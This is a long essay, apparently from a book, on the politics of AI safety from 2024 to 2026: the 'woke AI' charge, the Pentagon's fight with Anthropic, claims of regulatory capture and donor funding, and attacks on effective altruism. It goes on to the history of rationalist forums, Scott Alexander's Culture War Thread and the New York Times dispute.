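The charge of censorship depends on the word "safety", whose meaning widened to cover three different concerns. Axios' 2024 article *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* describes the change. Researchers first used "AI safety" for the danger that an advanced AI would pursue its own aims. Ethics specialists then warned about bias in software that police, lenders and employers use. After ChatGPT arrived in 2022, companies had to stop their chatbots from repeating the worst content on the internet, so they added guardrails, a patchwork of fixes to reduce bias, lies and hate speech.

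Some guardrails produced absurd results. If engineers push an image generator too hard towards showing professionals who aren't white, it may produce an all-Black portrait of America's founding fathers, and Google's Gemini made similar pictures in early 2024. People on the right took such failures as proof that the companies had made their products "woke", a hostile word for progressive views on race and gender. Elon Musk led an effort to redefine safety as the removal of these limits, telling a conference that AI "should not be taught to lie".

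Conservatives had a fair complaint about Gemini, but it doesn't apply easily to people who fear extinction from AI. They mostly didn't write Gemini's guardrails, and many specialists in bias regard them as opponents. However, efforts to prevent catastrophe and efforts to prevent bias share tools. Paul Christiano and other safety researchers helped develop the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. Companies use it both to make chatbots refuse to explain how to build a bioweapon and to make them tactful about gender. Someone who distrusts how chatbots discuss gender has some reason to ask who controls the refusals. Musk spent years attacking woke AI, but he treats the danger of losing control of AI as a separate issue, and in September 2026 he backed a slowdown because of it.

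The Trump administration turned the complaint into policy. In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which tells agencies to buy only models that the administration considers free of ideological bias. That December David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, called state laws against "algorithmic discrimination" a kind of "ideological meddling". Smith (2026), in *The Trump Administration’s AI Policy Framework Has an Ideology*, replies that such bias can be measured. Researchers found that an algorithm widely used in American hospitals gave Black patients half the care it gave equally sick white patients. Fixing that error makes the algorithm more accurate, so Sacks's own standard, that models should "strive for the truth", supports the fix. Smith also notes that the administration's policy framework warns government against coercing AI companies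 to alter content for ideological reasons. That warning is hard to reconcile with an order that lets officials reject models they consider too ideological.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In a January 2026 speech, reproduced in *How to Think About the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* (Hendrix, 2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the department's AI "will not be woke" and that he would not employ models "that won't allow you to fight wars". Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first AI company to put its technology on the department's classified networks. It refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Some officials called these limits "Woke AI", according to The Week's *Hegseth gives Anthopic ultimatum on guardrails*.

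Neither limit concerns race or gender. In a statement quoted at length in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, the company supported AI for lawful foreign intelligence and accepted that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's systems aren't reliable enough to run them. On surveillance, it pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements without a warrant, a practice that members of Congress from both parties oppose.

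On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei until that Friday to drop the limits, and Amodei refused. Trump then called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth accused it of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and The Decoder's *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain* notes that it had never before given an American company that label. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the department's technology, said that Claude had a different "policy preference" built into it and could leave soldiers with ineffective weapons and body armour.

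The Dossier's *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control* makes a better case for the administration than Michael did. The newsletter argues that effective altruists believe they can calculate the right moral answer, and that some of them think this entitles them to override constitutional processes. A company that secretly sabotaged its product would violate the sound principle that elected governments should decide how a country fights. But a supplier that states its terms openly and accepts losing the contract overrides nobody, because the military can buy from someone else. The legal site Lawfare, quoted in The Week, saw a deeper problem in a defence secretary and a chief executive using private haggling to settle a matter that belongs to Congress.

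The Dossier also called Anthropic hypocritical. Just before the showdown, the company had loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it had championed for two years, because strict rules would hurt it in a competitive market. It had also taken money from Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. The criticism of the loosened policy was fair, and safety advocates later made it too.

Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a Biden-appointed federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. At the hearing, according to Law&Crime's *Judge smacks down Pete Hegseth's 'directive' after sternly grilling Trump admin lawyer*, the government's lawyer conceded that Hegseth's post barring military contractors from dealing with Anthropic had "no legal effect". On 27 August Lin ruled for the company on free speech, due process and the Pentagon's statutory powers. According to National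 Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026), the whole justification for the designation was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote after two of the three measures Anthropic challenged had been taken. It relied on the claim that Anthropic kept a back door into its models after delivery, which the government later dropped.

Lin also contrasted the Pentagon's behaviour with its stated fears. Days before he called Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply its technology. Officials continued to discuss using a newer Anthropic model, Mythos, for sensitive work, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. Gellis and Masnick (2026) quote the passages in which Lin treats Trump's and Hegseth's posts as evidence that they wanted to make an example of the company.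 CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* makes clear that her order doesn't require the government to use Claude. The order also left one other designation in place.

The ruling complicates the claim that AI safety means censorship, because Lin found that the government had punished an AI company for its speech, which concerned limits on government surveillance. The government's conduct also worried some conservatives. In *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, a commentary for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, Calvert (2026) criticised officials for "flimsy" security allegations and for berating businesses on social media.

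### Would rules entrench the leading labs?

Sacks had accused Anthropic of self-interest months before the Pentagon dispute. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing AI as something its makers grow without fully understanding it. Sacks accused Clark of hiding a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends its regulators to its own advantage. Similar accusations followed in September 2026, when Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that urged the leading companies to slow down and admit outside evaluators. The Dossier said he wanted a cartel whose compliance costs would shut out smaller rivals, with "a U.N. for AI" on top. Vice President JD Vance suggested the plan might be a "Trojan horse" for the companies already in front.

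This argument works only if the leading companies want regulation, the rules cost them less than their rivals, they come out ahead overall, and that gain is why they warn about AI.

Anthropic clearly wants regulation. OpenAI's position is less clear, since Sam Altman endorsed Amodei's essay within hours while the company's president was helping to fund campaigns against candidates who favour AI rules. Vance asked why companies would beg the government to regulate them, and regulatory capture is one possible answer. But a company that thinks its competitors will cut corners can't safely slow down alone, so it will want a rule that binds everybody. Because sincere and cynical companies would both ask for regulation, we can't infer a company's motive from the request alone.

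Whether the rules would hurt smaller rivals depends on which companies they cover. Amodei's evaluators would sit inside the leading firms, so a startup that builds an app on someone else's model would have no compliance costs. The companies just behind the leaders have more to lose, especially if they release open-weight models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall. But the firms that warned Congress against blanket limits on such models included Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Salesforce, by The Dossier's own list, and Nvidia has made the same case. None of these is a small competitor, and Nvidia earns more when everyone trains bigger models, so the self-interested companies Andreessen calls bootleggers are on both sides of the debate.

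Anthropic does not seem to have come out ahead. In 2026 it lost its Pentagon contract and spent six months in court. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on its two newest models, and the company shut off access to them until July. Masnick (2026), the editor of the technology blog Techdirt, observes that investors who had insisted that Biden would shut down powerful AI models cheered when Trump did so. An analysis on Lawfare called the resulting arrangement a licensing system in practice. The United States therefore already had something like the regime that critics of regulatory capture fear, but an administration that opposes regulation had imposed it, and Anthropic was the first company it hurt.

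An agreed slowdown could still benefit Anthropic, because a pause that begins while it and OpenAI are ahead tends to keep them ahead. Choosing its own examiner would also benefit the company. Amodei proposed METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, for that role. *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), a *New York Post* story, traced METR's roots to leading effective altruists. METR's work may well be good, but evaluators should be independent of the companies they inspect, and a regulator should choose them. This is the most useful point in the capture argument, and people who fear extinction from AI have the most reason to insist on it.

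The weakest part of this case is its account of motive. Albergotti (2025), who has long experience of corporate spin, judged in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". Liron Shapira, a commentator who campaigns on AI risk, agrees that Anthropic's staff are sincere, but thinks this makes matters worse because their example leads everyone else to think that building the technology is acceptable. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the 2023 extinction statement, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns against, and cited its February decision to loosen its rules. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some signatories were accelerationists, so the list doesn't reflect only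 the safety movement's view. The statement still counts against the idea that the movement is a cartel that mainly benefits Anthropic, because it came as the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Who pays for the fear

The charge about donors has the best evidence of the four. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, Dustin Moskovitz's foundation, was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. In December it reported that the RAND Corporation, which had helped draft Biden's executive order on AI, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Outside money has long paid for fellows in Congress, and nobody showed that these fellows took instructions. Still, a voter who called a senator's office about AI had no easy way to learn that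 the foundation was paying the adviser.

In November 2025, Sacks said that public distrust of AI was the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and its "propaganda money". *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) describes the evidence he cited, including research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies technology and culture. She had mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to its development. She traced more than $1 billion to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest, and concluded that the movement was "a top down one". Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of people in China, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

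The funders' own accounts confirm that Weiss-Blatt's map is broadly right about the money, but the poll doesn't support the claim about the public. Stanford University's AI Index, which published the same figures in 2025, put Canada at 40 percent and the Netherlands at 36, and no one thinks Moskovitz shaped Dutch opinion. If the donors had manufactured Americans' fear, Americans should also fear what the donors talk about. But Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes a blog on effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which billionaires in the movement rarely mention. Adelstein also thought the network "more fragmented and less sinister" than its critics say, and added that a risk can't be dismissed because rich people agree it is serious.

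That last reply is correct but incomplete. Funding doesn't show that a warning is insincere, because donors look for people who already agree with them, and a researcher who feared AI in 2012 wasn't doing it for a grant that arrived in 2017. But funding can determine which sincere believers get a staff, an office and a seat at a hearing. Without Open Philanthropy, Yudkowsky would still have written his posts, but far fewer officials would have met people who had read them.

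### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model first learns from an enormous body of text. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" and that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by 2030. He said many at OpenAI hadn't absorbed the stakes, while Anthropic understood them and raced anyway because it trusted no one else to act responsibly. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction. He feared a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it.

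Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, replied in public that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 percent and said that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. On 12 September Amodei published his essay on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, endorsed it the same day.

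Many readers on the right suspected a stunt, but Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios that he left before any of his shares vested, as Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports, so he gained nothing from a higher share price. A more careful version of the suspicion is that his warning was coordinated. The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper co-founded by Peter Thiel, pointed out that the *Wall Street Journal* published its interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. The general counsel of Encode AI was among the first to repost him. Encode AI is a campaign group that had supported a July letter in which employees of the leading labs called for a slower pace.

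Coxon clearly planned his announcement. People who resign in protest often give a newspaper the story first, which is a sensible way to publicize a warning. The Review's larger claim is that effective altruists turned a cybersecurity incident into a campaign. It uses old forum accounts, past employers, donations and romances to identify who belongs to the network, and this evidence shows that many of these people know each other. But OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the incident themselves, and the Review concedes that the slowdown might well reduce existential risk.

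According to DataRepublican, a pseudonymous right-wing researcher who maps the funding of non-profits, the backlash came to focus on effective altruism after influencers on X asked whether Coxon's post was part of a campaign. They traced the funding of groups such as METR and kept finding the label "effective altruism". Officials were using the label within days. Trump told Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, that "the robots will not be taking over". The Pentagon's technology office posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and, separately, "No dooming". On Fox News, Michael described a coordinated effort to scare people into irrational decisions that would benefit "incumbents", and spoke of "death-cult-like philosophies". By 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) had reported that the administration was casting effective altruists as the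 enemy.

Trump's own explanation, which Mother Jones quotes in full, was that the people warning about AI and complaining about data centres were the same people who had predicted that climate change would extinguish the world. "That HOAX never worked out for them," he wrote, "and now they're on to the next one." The comparison works only on people who already think climate change is a hoax, and the planet has warmed much as climate scientists forecast. But it tied AI to a dispute his supporters already knew, so voters with no view on AI could base one on their firm views about climate policy.

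Trump also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, thereby conceding that AI needs a guardrail. In June, his government had treated two of Anthropic's models rather like weapons. A president can, without contradiction, worry about criminals misusing AI and still laugh at the idea of AI taking over. But that position became harder to hold on 28 September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of its latest model because it appeared too dangerous in testing.

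The right never fully united behind the campaign. When Amodei warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, Steve Bannon and the activist Charlie Kirk both took the warning seriously, according to Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025). By December, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) was calling the Republicans "the AI party", because Trump's views are in effect the party's orthodoxy, but named Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley as dissenters. Some Trump allies again attribute such dissent to effective altruists, who helped start the conservative-facing group Humans First, as Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports.

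### "Shrimp over families"

In the last week of September, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council that no state or company could manage AI's risks alone (Yáñez-Richards, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). That same week, a memo against effective altruism circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo report that its author is a political adviser to Trump who does not work at the White House. The memo accuses the movement of preferring "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and possibly machine minds over Americans. It lists abortion, veganism and rights for "digital minds" as causes for alarm, though its author didn't tie Amodei directly to any of them. Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his work on safety. A senior official had earlier advised against a meeting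 with Trump because "Dario's a little too weird".

Other critics made philosophical objections. Sankar (2026), in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group that claims to see the future and to have the right to make others comply. Sankar is the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells software to the military. The Dossier objected that the movement ranks "utility" above family, God, country and truth. DataRepublican quoted St Paul against doing evil that good may come, and used the economist Friedrich Hayek's idea of the pretence of knowledge, the belief that a clever enough mind can compute the future and organise people's lives to fit it.

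The memo's list exaggerates real positions. Effective altruists send money abroad because a dollar saves more lives there. Some work to improve the welfare of shrimp, which farmers kill by the hundreds of billions. DataRepublican cites Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, whose estimates of animals' capacity for welfare can be read as making 32 shrimp equal to one human. DataRepublican acknowledges that the group denies it was setting absolute ratios of worth. Peter Singer, whom The Dossier attacks for his views on newborn infants, replied in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* that GiveWell estimates its donors' $2.6 billion will save more than 340,000 lives. He also asked how an administration that created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness.

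*The Economist* made a more thoughtful criticism in a leader that Hindustan Times ran as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. It faulted the administration for attacking the nerds instead of their arguments, and credited the movement with foreseeing how fast AI would improve. But it found the movement's moral arithmetic dangerous. It argued that nobody can reliably weigh the interests of trillions of people who don't exist yet. Because extinction is so bad, even a tiny chance of it can outweigh the interests of everyone alive, and people who add up billions of lives may lose sight of each person's dignity. The editors mainly feared that some effective altruists in Silicon Valley trust only themselves with the technology.

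Those are good reasons not to let effective altruists run the world by calculation, but much weaker reasons to ignore a warning about AI. DataRepublican argues that believers need only show that the chance of extinction isn't zero, since any chance multiplied by an infinite loss justifies anything. Ozy Brennan's reply to Torres also answers this argument, since Hubinger was talking about odds above 10 percent, not one in a billion. To answer Hubinger, a critic has to show that that estimate is wrong. Hayek's point also applies to both sides, because if nobody can calculate the future, nobody can calculate that racing ahead of China will turn out well.

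The charge of dishonesty is the hardest to answer because it also casts doubt on any reply. The Dossier argues that people who judge acts by their consequences will lie when the stakes are high, and that no stakes are higher than extinction. Its best example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who defrauded his customers. Its example from AI is weaker. Shapira publicly announced that he was registering as a Republican to make the issue bipartisan, and people trying to deceive Republicans don't usually announce their plans. And if concern about extinction is itself evidence of dishonesty, the argument discredits even honest people who raise it.

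### Pronouns and private lives

The most personal attacks avoided the arguments. The *New York Post* described METR's staff as "woke elitists" and globalists who believe in open borders and genderless pronouns. Chris Rufo, a conservative activist, joked that no regulatory body with a "they/them" on it would ever make a good decision. The *Post* then ran a story about the romantic partner of Nate Soares, MIRI's president and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The story barely discussed the book. Mother Jones, a left-wing magazine, concluded that the aim was to make AI's critics look sexually deviant, if only by association, and therefore untrustworthy. The Dossier and The Stanford Review also wrote at length about who had dated or lived with whom.

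Readers should be told when the president of an AI company is married to the man who ran one of the field's largest funders, because money and influence can pass between them. Soares's relationship, however, has no bearing on whether a superintelligent machine would obey its makers.

Mother Jones connects these stories to a wider pattern, in which Trump and Hegseth treat AI as something masculine and "dominant" that only a strong man can control. Their repeated use of the word "dominant" gives this interpretation some support. Fred Turner, a historian of technology at Stanford, told the magazine that Trump habitually turns policy debates into name-calling, where he can show off his machismo. Turner asked what the administration hopes to gain by talking about sexuality when the dispute is over land, water and electricity for data centres. The same question applies to the *Post*'s first story,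 whose focus on pronouns obscured the real issue of whether Anthropic should pick its own inspectors.

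## The case for open discussion and against guilt by association

Years before the *New York Post* wrote about pronouns at METR, rationalists had an explanation for attacks of this kind. They say they never joined the culture war. In their account, they set up places where people could argue politely about almost anything, a few participants argued for ugly things, and outsiders blamed the whole community. Critics then took the refusal to exclude those participants as proof that everyone shared their views.

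That account explains well how a reputation spreads, but less well what Scott Alexander, the community's most popular writer, privately thought about some of the guests. Since 2021 people have found it hard to argue about open discussion without arguing about him.

### "Politics is the Mind-Killer"

The rationalists' first policy on political argument was to avoid it. Yudkowsky's short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*, published in February 2007, argued that politics was a matter of life and death for our distant ancestors, and that people still argue about the minimum wage as if losing could get them killed. He compared arguments to soldiers. Once people know which side they are on, he wrote, they support every argument for it, because admitting that one is bad feels like stabbing an ally in the back.

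Yudkowsky took his example from AI research. In a standard puzzle about conflicting rules, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not, and the problem is to decide whether Nixon, who is both, is a pacifist. Yudkowsky suspected that whoever chose Nixon couldn't resist a dig at Republicans, and thought the choice distracted readers and made Republican students feel unwelcome in the field. He advised anyone who needs a political example when teaching clear thinking to use Louis XVI.

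This advice was modest, and Yudkowsky added that he wasn't asking people to be apolitical. He thought they should apply their rationality to politics individually. But the title works as a slogan, and members of LessWrong came to treat it as a rule. The site's introductory page linked to the essay in February 2009, shortly before the launch, as did the guidelines for front-page posts in 2017 and a moderators' notice about election talk in 2020. Members kept arguing about it. One titled a 2012 post "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer", and in 2022 someone asked whether anybody could write about abortion policy on the site without getting many downvotes.

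David Gerard, a Wikipedia administrator, posted more than three thousand comments on LessWrong in the early 2010s. According to *Reliable Sources* (2024), tracingwoodgrains's long and hostile profile of him, he thought the site had a libertarian outlook and that the slogan protected it from challenge. Gerard had a point, because people who agree not to discuss politics still have political assumptions, and newcomers who don't share them will notice.

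Alexander dropped the rule on Slate Star Codex. He wrote long posts on feminism, poverty and neoreaction (the anti-democratic movement around the blogger Curtis Yarvin). His comment section became the place for rationalists to have the arguments LessWrong discouraged.

### Nerds and feminists, 2014–15

The first big quarrel grew out of a comment that Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then at MIT, posted on his blog in December 2014. He was arguing with his readers about harassment in science. MIT had just found that Walter Lewin, a retired physicist, had sexually harassed a student online, and had taken down his lectures. Aaronson wrote that he had spent years of his youth terrified that a woman might discover he was attracted to her, and had once begged a psychiatrist for drugs that would chemically castrate him. He blamed this partly on feminist books and assault-prevention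 training. He said he agreed with nearly everything else in feminism but couldn't recognise himself in its picture of male privilege.

Amanda Marcotte, a feminist journalist, responded by mocking Aaronson and accusing him of blaming women for his own misery. Laurie Penny's reply in the *New Statesman* was much kinder. Penny had also been a shy, bookish and unhappy teenager, and had faced sexism as well. Penny argued that Aaronson's pain was real but didn't cancel the advantages that men have in science and technology.

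Alexander answered them both in January 2015 with a long post called "Untitled". He argued that the charge of "entitlement" falls hardest on timid men who have done nothing wrong, and that writers who jeer at awkward virgins are bullies whatever their politics. He also denied that nerds had driven women out of computing. He made that argument again in *Statement on New York Times Article* (2021), writing that high-school computer science classes are about 80 percent male, the same as big technology companies, so women mostly lose interest before any employer has a chance to discriminate.

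Alexander's figure is a good reply to people who blame hiring. It doesn't answer Penny, who was writing about what happens to clever girls as they grow up, which is when the figure shows them leaving. His argument about cruelty was stronger, since Marcotte had joked about a confession of despair that sounded suicidal. But he damaged his case in a 2014 post by comparing some feminists to Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. He says he meant a specific group who had taunted people until they were traumatised and suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the line out and asked readers to stop quoting it, but people kept quoting it.

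### The Culture War Thread

One reader who discovered Slate Star Codex through "Untitled", and thought it amazing, then spent two years on r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum set up by a fan, where the blog's followers next fought about politics. Arguments about the most heated subjects soon dominated the forum, so the moderators confined race, gender, Trump and similar topics to a single Culture War Thread that other users didn't have to read.

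Confining culture war topics to one thread had the opposite effect from what the moderators wanted. In *RIP Culture War Thread* (Slate Star Codex, February 2019), Alexander recalls that the thread began to draw thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of his blog. Its admirers accepted most of the criticisms but still thought it the most civil place online to argue about these topics. When critics called it a den of neo-Nazis, Alexander replied with figures from his reader survey, which had asked people whether they took part in the thread.

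| What participants in the thread told the survey | Share |
|---|---|
| Left of centre | 51% |
| Right of centre | 49% |
| At least somewhat favourable to Trump | about 14% |
| Against homosexuality | 13% |
| Opposed to using trans people's preferred pronouns | 9% |
| Alt-right | 7% |
| Neo-Nazi | one person |

The right-wing half contained few ordinary conservatives. Most were libertarians or neoreactionaries, although the survey described neoreaction rather gently, citing Singapore and the idea that prosperity and stability matter more than democracy. Opponents of Trump outnumbered his supporters by almost five to one, compared with 1.4 to one nationally at the time.

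Alexander also described the harassment he faced for hosting the thread. Strangers told his friends to drop him, saying he supported racists. People posted his real name on Twitter, and some created accounts just to do so. Someone offered money for information that would discredit him. Someone else rang the clinic where he worked as a psychiatrist, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired. When his whimsical post about mathematics and eating corn became popular on a mathematics forum, the discussion turned into a fight over whether anyone should link to a "neo-Nazi" site, although Alexander is Jewish and lost distant relatives in the Holocaust.

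He had a nervous breakdown, and in October 2018 he asked the moderators to move the thread somewhere that didn't carry his blog's name. The moderators and a few others voted five to four to move it. One moderator, who taught at a college, feared for his job. The thread reopened on a new forum, r/TheMotte, where the main post drew 4,243 comments in its first week.

Almost all of this rests on Alexander's word. He left out links and names to avoid rewarding his tormentors, and admitted that this made the story harder to prove. He also admitted that some of the abuse came from "my own bad opinions and my own bad judgment" and had nothing to do with the thread. But others could easily see the hostility. Aaronson's *De-sneering my life* (2019) describes spending hours every week reading SneerClub, a Reddit forum of about two thousand people who made fun of rationalists and their friends, and losing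 sleep over it. Aaronson, one of the friends who had urged Alexander to stop hosting the thread, thought nobody had lost any freedom of speech, since the conversation had moved, and that SneerClub had lost its best weapon.

The survey convinced fewer people than the harassment did. The reader who had come for "Untitled" replied under Aaronson's post that the thread "really [was] pretty bad". This reader pointed to an analysis of the blog's own comment section, which most people considered less right-wing than the Reddit forum. Right-wingers were in the majority once the analyst looked only at frequent commenters. A survey counts each participant once, even though a few people write most of the comments a visitor sees.

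Alexander himself had picked ten comments at random and found four neutral, three liberal and three conservative. That sample is far too small to show the thread's political balance. Even if 70 percent of the thread's political comments had been conservative, six picked at random would include three or fewer conservative ones about one time in four. He admitted that he rarely read the thread, and guessed that it only felt right-wing to Bay Area liberals who had never met a conservative. That guess doesn't fit someone who had argued there for two years. The survey does refute the claim that the thread was "only" or "entirely" neo-Nazis, which Alexander says people kept telling him, but it doesn't show what reading the thread was like.

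### The selection argument

Alexander used the story to explain something that had puzzled him. In a few years CNN, NPR, *The Atlantic* and many other outlets had closed their comment sections, usually while insisting how much they valued conversation. The *New York Times*, as he read its explanation, kept comments off controversial articles because it lacked the resources to moderate them. Yet the Reddit forum had found half a dozen good moderators who worked for nothing. He concluded that moderation was never the problem. Removing spam and slurs is easy, but once the moderators have done it, some of the remaining comments make polite, well-written arguments for things that most people find repulsive. Those comments are the dangerous ones. The argument goes roughly like this:

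1. Any large forum that lets people argue honestly about contested subjects will contain some taboo opinions, even after moderators have removed all the abuse.
2. The forum's enemies, and people who make a living from outrage, will pick out those opinions and publicise them.
3. Outsiders see only what somebody has picked out, so they come to believe that a rare opinion is typical of the forum, and then that the host shares it.
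4. If the host bans that opinion, the same people will publicise the next most offensive one.

So a host can either ban nearly everything or accept a terrible reputation, and the terrible reputation says very little about the forum.

The first three steps are convincing, and the arithmetic supports them. Alexander imagined a forum where taboo material is 1 percent of the comments but all that people hear about. In a week with 4,243 comments, 1 percent is 42, enough for a hostile reader to post six different appalling screenshots every day. The method works against any big group. The *Stanford Review* used a version of it in 2026, when it went through old forum accounts and presented what it found as evidence of what effective altruists are really like.

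But the 1 percent figure was hypothetical, and Alexander's own survey put the alt-right at 7 percent. If those participants commented as often as everyone else, they wrote about 300 comments a week. Most would have been about subjects like tariffs or television, but a regular reader would still have come across alt-right commenters every day without an opponent pointing them out.

The claim that critics always move on to the next worst opinion is the weakest, because it treats every ban as a step towards banning everything. Many forums ban white nationalism and still allow arguments about taxes and abortion. Alexander's experience gives the claim some support, since critics did turn to his own comment section after the thread left, though by then they were also quoting Alexander himself.

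### Who turns up, and who lets them in

Aaronson had argued that racists post on Reddit and YouTube, yet nobody concludes that the executives secretly agree with them. Another of his readers, who had joined SneerClub after coming to share its view of the thread, answered that a community differs from a platform. People use YouTube because everybody does, but they joined the Culture War Thread for its regulars and its manners, and the thread carried the name of a writer who praised it in public. In the post announcing the thread's move, Alexander had correctly pointed out that he was only an honorary moderator of a forum he neither created nor owned. He still had enough influence to get the thread moved, and the same post advertised its new home.

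The other objection is that open forums attract people whose opinions are banned elsewhere, however fair-minded the host is. Alexander made this point himself in a 2017 post, joking that a town that promises never to hunt witches will attract a few principled civil libertarians and an enormous number of witches. Some newcomers hoped to win others over to their views. A regular commenter on his blog with white nationalist views explained there that data on race and IQ were a useful way to start, because people who accept them can later learn to value racial loyalty for its own sake.

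The two-year veteran of the thread said that he or she had debated white nationalists calmly, as the rules required, and lost because they had more people and unlimited time. The veteran said other liberals got tired and left, which made the imbalance worse and gave those who remained more reason to leave. Aaronson, who had spent some hours in the thread, had a better impression of it. He saw appalling comments, but as often as not someone underneath was arguing patiently against them, which he thought was rare and worth preserving. He added that ridicule and exclusion had failed to stop Trump. Both descriptions could be accurate, because Aaronson was looking at single exchanges over a few evenings, while the veteran saw how the membership changed.

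This objection doesn't require anybody to be dishonest, which makes it harder to answer than the charge that hosts secretly agree with their guests.

### The New York Times affair

In early 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the *New York Times*, began work on an article about the blog Slate Star Codex. Its writer, Scott Alexander, understood that the article's subject was his early warnings about the coronavirus. He blogged under his first and middle names, and he objected when he learned that the paper would print his surname. He said that psychiatrists try to keep their private opinions from patients and that he had reason to fear for his safety. In June he replaced the whole blog with a protest. By his count 513,000 people read it, and hundreds or perhaps thousands cancelled their *Times* subscriptions.

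Metz defended the decision to publish Alexander's real name four years later, in ZMD's *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex* (2024). He said that Alexander was influential, and that a newspaper withholds facts about influential people only for a very good reason, such as protecting a source in a war zone. He considered professional ethics to be Alexander's concern, not the paper's, and added that he had found the name in less than five minutes.

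Several readers of the interview thought it would be a little silly for an article to withhold Alexander's surname when Metz had found it in five minutes. But Metz had started with the blog, and one reply pointed out that a patient, who would start with the name, would have a harder time finding the blog. After an article in the *Times* used the name, the blog would be the first thing a patient found. Metz gave good reasons for writing about Alexander, but when ZMD asked what the public gained from knowing the surname, he mostly repeated them.

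Alexander's supporters also helped to turn a dispute about privacy into a wider conflict with the press. *Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media*, Lewis-Kraus's July 2020 article in the *New Yorker*, describes how the investors Balaji Srinivasan and Paul Graham, among others, adopted Alexander as "a mascot and a martyr" in their own struggle with the media. Rationalists who say that critics dragged them into the culture war tend to leave out the part their allies played.

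Alexander left his job and started a new blog, Astral Codex Ten, under his full name. In February 2021 the *Times* published "Silicon Valley's Safe Space". Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself" in one post with Charles Murray, whom he identified as having proposed a link between race and IQ. Metz added that Alexander had noted Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent in another post. Alexander replied that the first post was about poverty, and that he and Murray both doubted a 55-year-old trucker in Kentucky could learn to code and wanted a guaranteed basic income. He also disputed the Voldemort line, the suggestion that he was a poor ally to women in technology, and his supposed links to right-wing figures such as Peter Thiel, with whom he had once exchanged about two sentences at a party.

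Alexander was plainly right about the Murray passage. A reader of the *Times* would assume that the two men agreed about race, and the post doesn't show that. When ZMD raised this with Metz, Metz granted that a writer can agree with someone about one thing and not another, but said that what he had written was true. He added that Alexander and his community often discussed race and IQ and were always "dancing around" the subject, and that a good deal of the reporting behind the story was not published. That may be so, but readers can't weigh reporting they haven't seen.

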